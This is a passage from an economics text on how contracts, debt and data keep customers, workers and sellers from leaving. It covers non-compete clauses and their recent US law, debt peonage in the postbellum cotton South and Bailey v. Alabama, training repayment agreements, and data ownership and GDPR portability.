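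Contracts expire, so the monopolist has to keep renewing them. If all 100 customers sign three-year contracts on the same day, a rival can wait and bid for all of them when the contracts end. If a third of the contracts end each year instead, only about 33 customers are free at once, and a rival that needs 40 can never bid for enough of them at the same time. Georgiadis mentions staggered expiry dates as a way to keep excluding rivals indefinitely.

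A ban on exclusive contracts may not help much either, because a seller can get a similar result by having customers commit to buy a fixed quantity for years ahead. Large cloud customers make a similar commitment when they agree to minimum spending. Georgiadis points out that quantity commitments are weaker than exclusivity in one respect, because customers may pay for a rival's product as well as the one they committed to buy if the rival's is sufficiently better.

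Courts have dealt with similar contracts. Rasmusen and colleagues mention that Alcoa, the aluminium producer, got electricity companies to promise not to supply its rivals, and that a court believed the United Shoe Machinery Corporation's leases stopped customers from leasing competing machines. These cases show that firms have tried to exclude rivals by contract, but not how often they succeed or how much it costs customers.

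### Non-compete clauses

The evidence about contracts between employers and workers is much better. A non-compete clause bars a worker from joining or starting a competitor for some time after leaving. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, estimated that its proposed ban would affect about 18% of US workers, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Strategy On Noncompetes*. National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements* (2026), an article that takes the workers' side, puts the number at 30 million. Becker's ASC's *The rise and fall of the FTC's noncompete ban* (2026) gives higher estimates for doctors, at 35 to 45%.

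Suppose an engineer earns $60,000, a competitor offers $70,000, and the best job outside the industry pays $50,000. Under a one-year non-compete, an engineer who left would earn $10,000 less for a year outside the industry, then $10,000 more each year at the competitor. Ignoring interest, the move breaks even after two years, so the clause should not deter an engineer who expects to work for another twenty years. It could easily deter one who cannot live on $50,000 for a year, or who expects the competitor to fill the job in the meantime.

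Oregon banned non-competes for most hourly workers in 2008. Lipsitz and Starr, in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2022), found that the ban raised hourly wages by 2 to 3% on average, and that workers changed jobs more often. Only a minority of hourly workers had signed non-competes. If the whole effect went to them, their wages rose by 14 to 21%, though Lipsitz and Starr think the true figure is lower because other workers probably gained too.

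This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the Chicago argument. If employers had been paying hourly workers extra to accept the clause, wages should have fallen once employers could no longer get the clause in return. The possible gain to other workers also resembles naked exclusion. A new firm may need several experienced people before it can open, so when one company's staff sign non-competes, other workers in the trade may lose a potential employer.

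A clause can keep people in their jobs even if no court would enforce it. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) surveyed American workers and found that those with non-competes were less likely to leave, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Many gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer, especially those who expected a lawsuit. Employers did not assign the clauses at random, so some of the difference may reflect the kinds of jobs that have them, but the workers' explanations suggest that the clause itself matters. The exit condition depends on the cost that a worker expects, and an employer can raise that expected cost by putting a void clause in the contract.

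### The law on non-competes

The FTC adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have banned nearly all non-competes. A federal court in Texas blocked it that August, before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025 under a new chair, Andrew Ferguson. Becker's ASC reports that at a workshop in January 2026 Ferguson called a blanket ban unlawful and told its supporters to take their case to Congress.

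The agency now pursues individual employers instead. So far it has brought one enforcement action, against a pet cremation company, and sent some warning letters to healthcare and staffing firms, according to National Law Review's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026).

The Workforce Mobility Act, a bill in Congress, would ban most non-competes, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. Senators reintroduced it in June 2025, and a House version followed on 1 September 2026, according to *Peters, Kean Reintroduce Legislation to Limit Noncompete Agreements, Boost Innovation and Productivity* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2026). *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a narrower House bill, introduced on 22 October, that would protect only workers below certain income thresholds.

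Whether a non-compete can be enforced against a worker currently depends mainly on the state. Some states refuse to enforce non-competes at all, and Washington recently joined them by enacting a full ban. Others allow them only above a certain salary or outside certain occupations. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* describes the new limits that many states have passed for healthcare workers since the federal ban failed. Elsewhere, courts generally uphold a clause if it is reasonable and protects something like trade secrets or client relationships. Florida, by contrast, strengthened non-competes for high earners with a law that took effect in July 2025.

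If Starr, Prescott and Bishara are right, a law that only stops courts from enforcing these clauses will solve just part of the problem. Workers also need to know that the clauses are void, or employers need a reason not to include them.

### What limits on exit protect

The main defence of these contracts is that people invest less when the other side can leave. For example, an employer that pays for a training course may lose the trained worker to a competitor that paid nothing. This problem is similar to hold-up. Dependent parties can also benefit from limits on exit, as the Alabama chicken farmers did while their contracts were long.

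Farrell notes that how far the defence applies depends on whether the investment would also make it more worthwhile to deal with an outsider. Training in a widely used skill does this, since any competitor would value it. A company doesn't need a non-compete to protect training in its own filing system, because no competitor would pay more for a worker who had it.

An employer can try to protect its secrets by asking workers to sign a confidentiality agreement, which restricts them much less than a non-compete. But a breach of a confidentiality agreement is harder to detect, because an employer can find out where a former employee works more easily than what that person has told a new employer.

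There is some evidence that employers train workers more when it is harder for them to leave, but the workers do not appear to get the benefit in their pay. Starr's *Consider This* (2019) compared occupations that use non-competes heavily with those that seldom do, across states that enforce the clauses to different degrees. Going from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training, most of it paid for by employers, and with hourly wages about 4% lower.

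A real investment does not justify every barrier to leaving that the parties might agree on. In Spier and Whinston's model the investment is real, but the buyer and seller still set damages above the level that is best for society, because high damages help them take profit from the rival. The two FTC commissioners who voted against the 2024 ban, Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, wanted regulators to weigh the harms and benefits of each non-compete separately. Case-by-case review could identify the justified ones, but it is slow, and a worker who wrongly believes a clause is enforceable may never challenge it.

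The case for non-competes is reasonable for staff who receive expensive general training or know valuable secrets, but weak for hourly workers who do neither. Some employers protect their spending on training more directly, by requiring workers who leave early to repay its cost. Those workers can join any competitor, but they leave with a debt.

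## Debt as a barrier to exit

A debt makes it harder to leave only if the debtor would bear less of it by staying. This happens if the whole sum comes due when the debtor leaves, if only the current creditor will lend the debtor what they need next, or if the law punishes people who quit while they owe money. A car loan from a bank doesn't make it harder for a worker to change jobs, because they owe the same amount whoever employs them.

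Having to repay a debt early is a weak barrier to exit when the debtor can borrow elsewhere on similar terms. Someone who owes 1,000 at 8% can repay it with a new loan of 1,000 at 8% and be no worse off. It becomes a serious barrier when nobody else will lend, whether the debtor is a farmer, a government or an AI developer. Even with other lenders, the barrier remains if the debt would shrink or disappear were the debtor to stay, as some debts for job training do. Leaving then costs the debtor the amount that would have been forgiven, even if they can easily borrow it.

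### A tenant's account

A tenant farmer has no savings. Each spring he borrows 100 from the local merchant for seed, food and tools, at 40% interest until the harvest. His crop sells for 130, and the merchant takes all the money.

| Year | Old debt | New loan | Owed at harvest | Crop | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 140 | 130 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 154 | 130 | 24 |
| 3 | 24 | 100 | 173.6 | 130 | 43.6 |

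After the tenant repays the season's 100, the crop leaves 30 for interest. The interest on that loan alone is 40, and he also owes interest on earlier shortfalls, so the debt grows faster each year. The merchant may never collect the 43.6, but he still lends 100 every spring and receives 130 every autumn. The old debt also gives him a claim on anything extra from a good harvest.

At the start, a lender who charged 25% would have saved the tenant, because he would have paid 25 in interest and finished the year with 5. After three years, that rate is too high. If the new lender takes over the old debt of 143.6, the interest is almost 36 a year and the debt keeps growing. The tenant now needs a rate below about 21% for the debt to shrink.

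A better crop also has to come early. A crop that sold for 150 every year would leave the farmer 50 for interest. That would cover the interest on the first loan, but not the 57 due in the fourth year if the better crops started only then. A single bumper crop worth a little over 201 would clear the account, but he would have to borrow again the next spring. If a court discharged the debt, he would also start again from zero and owe 43.6 three harvests later, unless he used his freedom to find a cheaper lender.

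Another employer might buy him out by paying the merchant 43.6, if it expected to earn more than that from his work. *Constructing debt* (Pizzolato, 2024) quotes a Texas planter who said he had paid off a $250 debt to get one Mexican worker. But if the new employer adds the payment to the worker's account, the worker owes the new employer instead, and he gains only if the new terms are better.

### Spending to make leaving worse

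So far we have assumed that the creditor does not affect the debtor's alternatives. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model an employer who can pay to make a worker's alternatives worse. They call this spending "guns", but the term also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and influence over the courts.

The employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, and offers a contract. A worker who refuses gets their outside option, ū, minus g. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes success likelier. The employer can pay a wage after success and inflict a punishment after failure, but cannot fine a worker who has no money. The worker accepts if

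expected wage − expected punishment − cost of effort ≥ ū − g

For a given level of effort, each unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. Because the employer pays that wage only when the work succeeds, each unit saves it an average of 0.8 on a worker who succeeds 80% of the time. The employer adds coercion until another unit would cost more than it saves. If the next unit costs a tenth of the number of units already in use, the employer stops at 8 units for this worker and at 5 for one who succeeds half the time.

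In the model, employers use less coercion on workers who have better options elsewhere. Such a worker needs a higher wage for each success, so the employer settles for less effort. Success then becomes rarer, so the employer pays the wage less often and coercion saves it less money.

The result depends on the employer having to motivate workers because it cannot dictate their effort. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the employer could order the ideal amount of work, the level of coercion would not depend on the worker's outside option. They also assume that employers do not compete for workers, which fits serfs and captives better than people who change farms every winter.

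Coercion by one employer also helps the others, because workers have less reason to escape if they may end up with another coercive employer. Each unit of average coercion across employers lowers the value of a worker's outside option by one unit if half of those who escape end up with such an employer, and by four units if 80% do.

Labour shortages can increase or reduce coercion. They raise the price of what workers produce, which makes it more profitable to coerce workers into greater effort, but they also raise wages elsewhere, which gives workers better alternatives. Coercion also varies with how easy it is to use, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect to depend mainly on laws and institutions. An employer can coerce workers much more if the police will bring back anyone who leaves before repaying a debt.

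### Merchants in the cotton South

The American South after the Civil War is a test case for debt as a barrier to exit. Many former slaves and poor white farmers worked small plots as tenants, and their only collateral was a crop they had not yet grown. Banks were scarce. *Credit Merchandising in the Postbellum American South* (Molinari, 2002) reports that in 1900 the cotton states had one bank for every 17,548 people, compared with one for every 7,337 in the whole country. Country merchants sold supplies on credit instead, and new laws let them take a claim on the future crop.

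Ransom and Sutch argued in *Debt Peonage in the Cotton South After the Civil War* (1972) that this system trapped farmers, and developed the argument in their 1977 book, *One Kind of Freedom*. Merchants charged one price for cash and a higher one for credit. Ransom and Sutch calculated that the difference amounted to an average interest rate of 60%, far more than they thought the costs of default and supervision could justify. At that rate, the tenant in the example would still have owed 30 after his first harvest instead of 10.

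They attributed these prices to local monopoly. They estimated that stores were 5.5 to 9 miles apart on average. A farmer could need most of a day to visit two. A farmer who failed to pay off his account at harvest had to deal with the same merchant again.

Merchants could also use credit to decide what farmers grew. Ransom, Sutch and colleagues (1995), in *The trap of debt peonage*, cite Henry Grady's 1889 complaint that a farmer who planted less cotton got less credit. In a later study of 11,202 farms, *One Kind of Freedom: Reconsidered*, Ransom and Sutch concluded that 30% of farms in the cotton regions were locked into cotton and another 16% grew too much food in an effort to stay out of debt.

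Other economists doubted that merchants could have kept so much power. Brown and Reynolds (1973), in *Debt Peonage Re-examined*, complained that Ransom and Sutch had never defined debt peonage precisely. They argued that if merchants lent on fair terms but overcharged for supplies that borrowers had to buy, newcomers could undercut them by selling the supplies without offering credit. They also pointed out that corn and hog production per person fell between 1860 and 1890. If monopoly was the cause, the merchants' power must have grown over those years, which would be very hard to establish.

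The number of stores in the cotton South grew by 18.5% a year from 1870 to 1875, and more slowly after that, according to figures Molinari takes from the economist Claudia Goldin. Opening a store required little capital. Farmers did not need to shop often, so they could have travelled to a distant store when there was little work to do. Ransom and Sutch replied that local society shunned outsiders and that landlords could stop tenants from changing merchants.

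Molinari suggests that merchants' knowledge of their customers protected them from competition. A merchant who inspected his customers' fields knew which of them were likely to repay, but a newcomer didn't. A newcomer who saw high prices could conclude that local farmers were bad risks and that the village couldn't support a second store. In her model, new stores still open where customers are reliable, so high average prices don't contradict frequent entry. But the model doesn't show that merchants actually set their prices this way.

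In *Debt peonage in postbellum Georgia*, Fishback (1989) used data from the state's agriculture department and found that debt left over after the harvest was not a major problem there in the 1880s. Farmers with higher incomes were less often in debt. Those who relied on bought supplies were more likely to be in debt and to rely on bought supplies again, but their past reliance did not affect what they planted. This counts against the claim that merchants forced farmers into cotton, at least in Georgia.

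A farmer without old debts could still depend on a merchant. If the tenant's crop had sold for 145, he would have paid the 140 he owed and kept 5. By spring he would have needed to borrow another 95, perhaps from the same merchant at the same 40%. Fishback's finding is therefore stronger evidence against ever-growing debt than against a local credit monopoly. He found most of his other results consistent with either monopoly or competition.

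Tenant farmers moved often, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that debt held them in place. Reed College's *Sharecropping and the Predatory Practices of the South*, which summarises a history by Edward Ayers, reports that more than half of share tenants stayed on each farm for a year or less. The most heavily indebted tenants were the most likely to leave. But tenants who moved left behind their local reputation for hard work, and without one they could get credit only on very bad terms.

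### When leaving became a crime

Alonzo Bailey agreed to work for a year on an Alabama farm for $12 a month and took a $15 advance, which the company would recover by paying him $10.75 a month instead. He left in February 1908, after a little over a month, without repaying the advance.

Alabama law made it a crime to obtain such an advance with intent to defraud. Since 1903, it had also let a jury infer that intent solely because a worker left without good cause and did not repay. A state rule of evidence prevented Bailey from testifying about intentions he had not told anyone. The court fined him $30, with 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay the fine and court costs; 116 of those days were for the costs. At his agreed wage, the $15 advance was about 38 days' pay.

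In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It defined peonage as compulsory service in payment of a debt and held that it violated the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude, even if the worker had agreed to the contract. An employer could sue a worker for breaking a contract, but the state could not use the threat of punishment to make the worker fulfill it. The court also noted that a worker who completed the service or returned the money escaped punishment, which suggested that the law's purpose was to make people work.

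Justice Holmes dissented, arguing that any penalty for breaking a contract encourages people to keep it, and that a fine merely adds to the encouragement a lawsuit already provides. He also warned that employers with no remedy against workers who left would offer worse terms. The exit condition supports part of his argument, because it includes both damages and prison as costs of leaving. But a creditor who sues a man with no money usually recovers very little, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the man less reason to stay than the threat of prison does.

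Fines could also create the debt. Pizzolato describes the case of Ed Rivers. An Alabama court convicted him of petty theft and charged him $15 plus $43.75 in costs. A man named Reynolds paid, and Rivers had to work for him in return. When Rivers left, the court charged him another $87.05, and a second employer paid it in exchange for his labor. In 1914 the U.S. Supreme Court held that this arrangement was peonage too, because a worker who quit faced a new punishment.

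Other laws discouraged employers from hiring away each other's workers. The pamphlet *Peonage*, written while these laws were in force, lists penalties for enticing workers away from their employers among the ways Southern states compelled labour. Such a penalty makes it harder for a new employer to help an indebted worker leave. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* adds that corrupt local officials helped employers in several counties.

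The Supreme Court's rulings did not end peonage. Pizzolato cites a study of 237 Black farming families in Macon County, Alabama, in the 1930s. Over one year, 26% went further into debt, 61.7% broke even and 9.4% came out ahead. Landlords kept the accounts, and only they knew what the cotton had sold for, so nobody could tell how many of the debts were real. One worker said he had been in debt for twelve years and that he could not argue with a man holding a gun. Planters also threatened to flog or murder people who fled, and the police helped them recover workers from new employers.

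A lower interest rate would not have freed a tenant whose landlord falsified the balance. Owing money to a merchant as well sometimes helped more, because the merchant wanted an honest settlement, which made it harder for the landlord to take everything.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model fits some of this history. Arrests of Black people on false charges of debt were common at harvest time, when labour was most valuable. By the end of the 1940s, large numbers of Black workers were moving north, and growers were relying more on Mexican workers, who had fewer alternatives. But federal prosecutors also began to pursue peonage more seriously between 1939 and 1944, so better outside options cannot fully explain the decline of peonage.

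Carried-over debt was probably the least important source of control over farmers. In Georgia it seems to have been uncommon, and heavily indebted tenants often left anyway. The shortage of other lenders better explains why farmers paid so much for credit, and perhaps why some planted so much cotton. Law and violence did most to keep people on a particular farm, and debt often served as the excuse. Angelo (1995), in *Wage labour deferred*, similarly argues that land tenure, labour law and credit worked together, and that planters rather than merchants were mainly responsible for creating the system.

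### Paying for a journey or a training course

People also go into debt to reach a better job. In the 17th and 18th centuries, hundreds of thousands of poor Europeans paid for their passage to the Americas by promising several years of work. *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor* (Conning and Kevane, 2005) points out that a ban on these contracts would have hurt migrants who had no other way to pay.

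A contract can help the worker who signs it and still harm workers as a group. In Conning and Kevane's model, landlords rent out land on condition that the tenant also works for them, which reduces competition for labour and lowers what all workers can earn. Exclusive contracts can similarly hurt customers who never signed them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention a model by Garance Genicot in which workers are collectively better off without the option of bonded labour, because other forms of credit then develop.

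Mexican farm workers who came to the United States under the Bracero Program, which ran from 1942 to 1964, often arrived in debt. One recalled paying a bribe of 700 pesos to get on the list, about fourteen weeks' wages for a Mexican miner at the time. Many owed the money to lenders or relatives at home and would still have owed the same amount if they left the farm. But the contract tied each worker to one employer, and a worker who lost the job faced deportation and could no longer earn enough to repay. Some growers added to the debts by overcharging for food, and asked workers who still owed money at the end to stay on without pay.

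The International Labour Organization estimated in 2005 that 12.3 million people were in forced labour worldwide. The estimate is old and covers all forced labour, not just work to pay off debts.

The power that a *training repayment agreement* gives an employer depends on how the bill for leaving early changes over time. Suppose the bill starts at 6,000 and the agreement lasts two years. If the employer writes off 250 for each month worked, a competitor that pays 300 a month more can offer the worker a better deal at any time. If the full 6,000 stays due until the last day, that offer is attractive only in the first four months. After six months, the worker would gain 5,400 over the rest of the two years but owe 6,000. With one month left, the worker can avoid the whole bill by staying, and would tolerate almost any treatment that seemed less bad than losing 6,000. An agreement that keeps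 the full bill due therefore gives the employer the most power just before it ends.

A competitor may pay off a worker's training debt, though probably not if the training was a week of instruction in the employer's own procedures. If the employer can dismiss the worker and still collect the money, it can also use the debt as a threat.

Under the reasoning in *Bailey*, an agreement like this is not peonage as long as the worker owes only money and can quit without facing prison. A worker with enough savings can pay and leave at any time, but one who has no savings and cannot get a loan may have to stay. That could happen even under the version with monthly write-offs, since after six months the employer could still demand 4,500 at once.

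## Data that others hold

A worker who pays off a training debt takes the training to the next job, but a shop that leaves an online marketplace usually leaves behind its ratings and its record of who bought what, even if it owes nothing. Both the shop and the marketplace may call these records their own data, though legally neither is quite right.

### Who owns data

A company called Your Response managed a subscriber database for a magazine publisher, Datateam, which grew dissatisfied and tried to end the contract. After a dispute over fees, Your Response refused to give Datateam access to the database until it paid. It claimed a right similar to a garage's right to keep a car until the owner pays for repairs. The English Court of Appeal rejected the claim in 2014, according to Out-Law News' *Information held in electronic databases not property which can be possessed*. A firm can own the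 disk that holds the information, or a copyright in it, but Lord Justice Floyd said that the information itself had never been property.

Datateam won because withholding a copy broke the contract. Mondaq's *Holding Data Hostage* points out that a supplier could still keep the data if the contract allowed it. Even a supplier with no such right may gain from a delay. Gowling WLG's *I want my data back* says that outgoing suppliers often hold on to data to get disputed bills paid or to charge for the transfer. A publisher that needs its subscriber list this week may pay what the supplier demands and dispute it afterwards.

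An Act that became law in England and Wales on 2 December 2025 confirms that a thing, including a digital one, can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal right such as a debt. The courts will decide which things qualify, as the Law Commission explains in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* (2025). The Commission, which recommends legal reforms, expects crypto-tokens to qualify but not ordinary files. Its *Digital Assets* (2025) explains that a file is not *rivalrous*, meaning that one person's use of it does not necessarily interfere with another's. Many people can read copies of the same file, whereas only one person can spend a token. Email accounts will probably not qualify either, according to Out-Law News' *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*.

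American law is no more helpful to someone whose data disappears. Grimmelmann and Mulligan (2023) note that a person who deletes someone's data may not be liable, although they clearly would be for destroying that person's car. They propose that anyone who controls at least one copy should count as possessing the data. Under that rule, a shop and a marketplace could both possess the same sales records, but the rule would not help a shop that had never obtained a copy.

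In *No One Owns Data*, Determann (2019) concludes that nobody owns data as such in the United States or the European Union, and that nobody should. He advises companies to use trade secret programmes, contracts that restrict access, and technical security. Trade secrecy protects valuable information only while its holder keeps it confidential, and doesn't stop others from discovering the same facts independently.

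The EU also protects collections of data. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996) lets someone who has invested substantially in a database stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. A marketplace might therefore have a right over its whole collection of ratings even though nobody owns the individual ratings. Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data* (2021) argues that this right has become another obstacle to using data instead of making more data available.

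### The right to decide what the contract leaves out

Since the law settles so little, much depends on who has the records and on the contract's terms for them. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, start from the fact that contracts always leave gaps, because covering every possible situation would cost too much. They define ownership of an asset as having the *residual control rights*, which let the owner decide everything about the asset that no contract has settled.

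In their example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book then looks likely to sell more, but the contract doesn't mention a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. If the printer owns it, they can threaten to refuse in order to get a larger share of the profit.

The second run still happens, because both sides gain from agreeing to it. The damage occurs earlier, when a party that doesn't own the asset invests less because it fears hold-up. Changing the owner only moves the problem, because the party that loses the residual rights then has less reason to invest. Grossman and Hart expect the parties to choose the owner that minimizes this distortion.

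Suppose a potter sells through a marketplace. The contract fixes the commission but doesn't cover how high her shop will appear in search results, whether she can download a list of past customers, or who gets the records if the marketplace goes bankrupt. The marketplace decides these things because it runs the site and holds the records.

A seller on a marketplace could spend 30 on better packaging and faster delivery, which would bring good ratings and repeat orders worth 50. After she does, the marketplace starts charging for a prominent place in search results. She and the marketplace bargain over the charge, and we can assume that they split equally whatever would be lost if she left. If she can't take her ratings and customer records with her, the whole 50 would be lost, so she keeps 25. If she expects to keep only 25, she won't spend the 30.

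If she could take the records and ratings to another site, where they would be worth 30, she would invest. She could get that 30 without any agreement, so an agreement would give her 30 plus half of the remaining 20, or 40 in total.

The marketplace could also invest. For 20, it could analyse the potter's sales records to learn which designs sell best. The results would be worth 32 if she stays and 16 if she leaves, because they would also help other potters. The marketplace would get that 16 plus half of the remaining 16, or 24, which is more than the analysis costs. But if the potter could leave with the only copy of her records, the marketplace would have nothing without her. It would then get only half of the 32, or 16, and would not do the analysis because it costs more than that.

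The parties would have to choose which investment to protect if the asset were a printing press, but each can have a copy of sales records, which makes both investments worthwhile. Ratings are harder to share this way because the potter's copy is worth 30 only if buyers on the other site believe it.

Grossman and Hart make a similar comparison between insurance agents. An independent agent owns the client list, while an agent employed by the insurer does not. They argue that if an insurer owned the list and all other important assets, its "independent" agents would be in the same position as employees. The potter owns her kiln, but in this respect she is closer to an employee than her legal status suggests.

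In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1988) add that an owner can dismiss one person and keep everything else, whereas an outsider can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The marketplace can drop the potter and keep its buyers, software and ratings, but to stop dealing with its managers she has to give up her ratings.

The theory is less reliable for predicting who will own what. *The Firm as a Subeconomy* (1998) objects that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do, even though firms own almost all the assets they use and employees rarely own any. The theory also doesn't show that a marketplace will squeeze its sellers. Grossman and Hart model a single deal, and acknowledge that a repeated relationship may work differently. A marketplace that wants to attract new potters has some reason to treat its current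 ones well.

### How data protects a supplier

Data can strengthen a supplier's position in three ways. Users would lose their own records if they left, the pooled records of many users improve the product, and the supplier can learn from a user's records how much it can charge that user. These effects protect a supplier in different circumstances and stop working at different points, though people often confuse them.

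A music service with years of a listener's history can make better suggestions than one the listener has just joined. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, call this *within-user learning*. It creates a switching cost that helps the service keep existing listeners but doesn't help it attract people who have no history with any service. The switching cost stops growing when more history no longer improves the suggestions. If a hundred songs are enough to learn someone's taste, a listener of ten years loses no more by leaving than a listener of one year.

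*Across-user learning* pools different customers' data, so it can also help a supplier win new customers. But the benefit of extra data often shrinks as the amount of data grows. Suppose a service predicts something by averaging independent records. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of records, so if 10,000 records give an error of 1%, 160,000 give 0.25%. A new rival with 10,000 records would be noticeably worse than an incumbent with 160,000. If both then collect a hundred times as much data, the incumbent still has sixteen times as much as its rival, but its error is 0.025% and the rival's is 0.1%, a difference few customers would care about.

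The benefit of additional data shrinks more slowly when a service must handle many rare cases, as a search engine does. In a live traffic map, old records soon become useless, so a large archive offers little protection against competitors, but having many drivers on the road today still helps.

Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning* that pooled data doesn't always create a network effect, and that the effects it does create are usually weaker than other network effects and less likely to lock users in. A person who moves alone to a new messaging service has nobody to talk to, while a driver who moves alone to a less popular map gets somewhat worse directions. In Hagiu and Wright's model, if a product improves while customers are still using it, they have a reason to care how many other people will join later, and the market can tip towards the supplier they expect to win. Buyers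 of a product that never changes after purchase only need to know how good it is now.

Hagiu and Wright warn that making incumbents share their data, an obvious remedy, could leave customers worse off overall. One possible reason is that a supplier that had to give its rivals everything it learned from a customer would gain less from winning that customer, so it would offer a smaller early discount.

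Data used to set individual terms doesn't have to improve the product. Suppose a supplier could add at most 10, 20 and 30 to three customers' bills before they left. If it must charge everyone the same, it does best to add 20, which loses the first customer and brings in 40 from the other two. If it knows each customer's limit, it can collect 60 and keep all three. Once it knows the limits exactly, more data doesn't help it set terms. A rule that everyone must pay the same price, like the one for American toll-free numbers, would also prevent the supplier from using what it knows.

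Such data keeps rivals out mainly when the incumbent also knows which customers are worth having. The merchant in the cotton South who had inspected his customers' fields had this advantage over a newcomer. A rival that makes everyone the same offer tends to win the customers the incumbent was happy to lose. If customers could show the rival their records, it could bid for the good customers too.

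### Sharing without using up

Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build a theory on the fact that many firms can use the same data at once. If three car companies each have records of 100 million miles of driving and pool them, each has records of 300 million miles and none loses its own. For a prediction based on an average, as in the example above, the typical error would fall by 42%. But sharing data also helps a company's competitors, and Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data for fear that a better competitor will displace them.

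In Jones and Tonetti's model, giving consumers property rights over data can bring the economy close to the best possible outcome. Consumers can sell the same data to several firms and withhold what they would rather not reveal. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti accept that drivers would pay more for a Tesla if the company no longer had exclusive use of their data, but think fees from selling the data to several firms could make up for the higher price.

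The Law Commission won't treat files as property because people can share them without using them up, but Jones and Tonetti want to give consumers property rights in data for much the same reason. Determann fears that property rights would restrict speech and science. Open Future proposes access rights that don't exclude anyone else.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The objection is fair, because a firm that shares its customer list still has the list but loses the advantage of being the only one with it. A consumer's property right may also be worth little if a dominant service can demand exclusive use of the data as a condition of joining. These problems weaken the case for consumer ownership more than the case for sharing. When two parties have both helped create records,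 as the potter and the marketplace did, giving each a copy will often work better than deciding which one owns them.

### The right to take data away

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to data *portability*. According to *The Right to Data Portability* (Kuebler-Wachendorff, 2021), this lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass it to another organisation without hindrance. The right applies when the organisation processes the data automatically, on the basis of consent or a contract. It covers personal data, so it wouldn't cover most of a company's business records. A later law, the EU Data Act, deals with switching between cloud providers.

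Few people seem to know about the right, and fewer still seem to use it. In a 2020 survey of 995 Germans, described in bidt's *Data portability between online services*, only about a quarter had heard of it. Two-thirds had already switched from one online service to another, so roughly four in ten or more must have switched without knowing about the right. IAPP's *Data portability in the EU* reports little or no case law, although the scope of the right is vague enough to invite disputes, which also suggests that few people use it.

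*Data Portability between Online Services* tested how services comply with Article 20 and found that popular ones let users export significantly more data than less popular ones. The popular services also offered more ways to import data. The study attributes this to the lack of any system for sending data directly from one service to another. Large companies have the most customers to lose, but they risk little by handing over files that their rivals can't easily import. Jens Großklags, a researcher interviewed in bidt's *Piggybacking data*, likewise says companies provide exports but his team found hardly any attractive offers to import data.

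In *If Data Portability is the Solution, What's the Problem?*, Lenard (2020) doubts that portability would help new firms much, because people can usually start using a new service without moving their data. The German survey partly supports him. But about a quarter of its respondents had wanted to leave a service and hadn't done so, and a potter with five years of ratings has more to lose than someone trying a second photo app.

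People may not switch providers even when transferring is very easy. Banks can transfer a customer's current account, including incoming salary payments, within seven days, yet Giovannetti and Siciliani (2020) report in *The Impact of Data Portability on Platform Competition* that switching has stayed below 5%. Switching has risen over the last decade in insurance and energy, which had no data portability. Giovannetti and Siciliani suggest this is because insurance policies and fixed energy tariffs expire, which prompts people to compare offers, while a bank account has no end date.

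### When portability helps the incumbent

Portability can even make it harder for users to leave. Article 20 covers data that users provide, but Lam and Liu (2019) point out in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?* that it doesn't cover what a company derives from that data, such as recommendations. If users expect to be able to leave easily, they may give the incumbent more data, which lets it derive more that they can't take with them.

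For example, a listener who is afraid of getting stuck with a music service rates only 40 songs. Leaving would mean rating them again, a loss of 4, and giving up recommendations worth 8, so the switching cost is 12. With portability, the listener can take the ratings along, and so rates 100 songs. If the recommendations are now worth 15 more than a rival's, the switching cost has risen from 12 to 15. It wouldn't rise if the rival could make equally good recommendations from the exported ratings, so the result depends on how far ahead the incumbent is at analysing data.

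Giovannetti and Siciliani reach a similar conclusion with a model of two-sided platforms in which some users find it harder to switch than others. Making it easier for those users to leave can hurt new firms, because the incumbent then has fewer captive customers to profit from and competes harder.

Neither model shows that portability usually backfires, and the case of toll-free numbers shows that it can work very well. But unlike a telephone number, which is fully useful as soon as calls reach the new company, most exported files are not fully useful on arrival.

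### What a file leaves out

An exported file may lack information about other people. New York University's Engelberg Center gives the example of a social network user whose friends haven't agreed to the export. Leaving out the friends' names, photos and side of private conversations protects their privacy but makes the file much less useful to a competitor, while including them means the friends lose control over their own information. The Center thinks portability could do more for competition in music streaming or fitness tracking, where a person's history is useful without anyone else's.

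A file is also out of date as soon as anything changes. Datateam's subscriber database needed frequent adjustments every day, so if Datateam had used a month-old copy, it would have sent magazines to people who had cancelled. A rival may also be able to read a file but not use it, because the original service relied on software the rival doesn't have. An AI assistant's memory of its user may raise the same problem.

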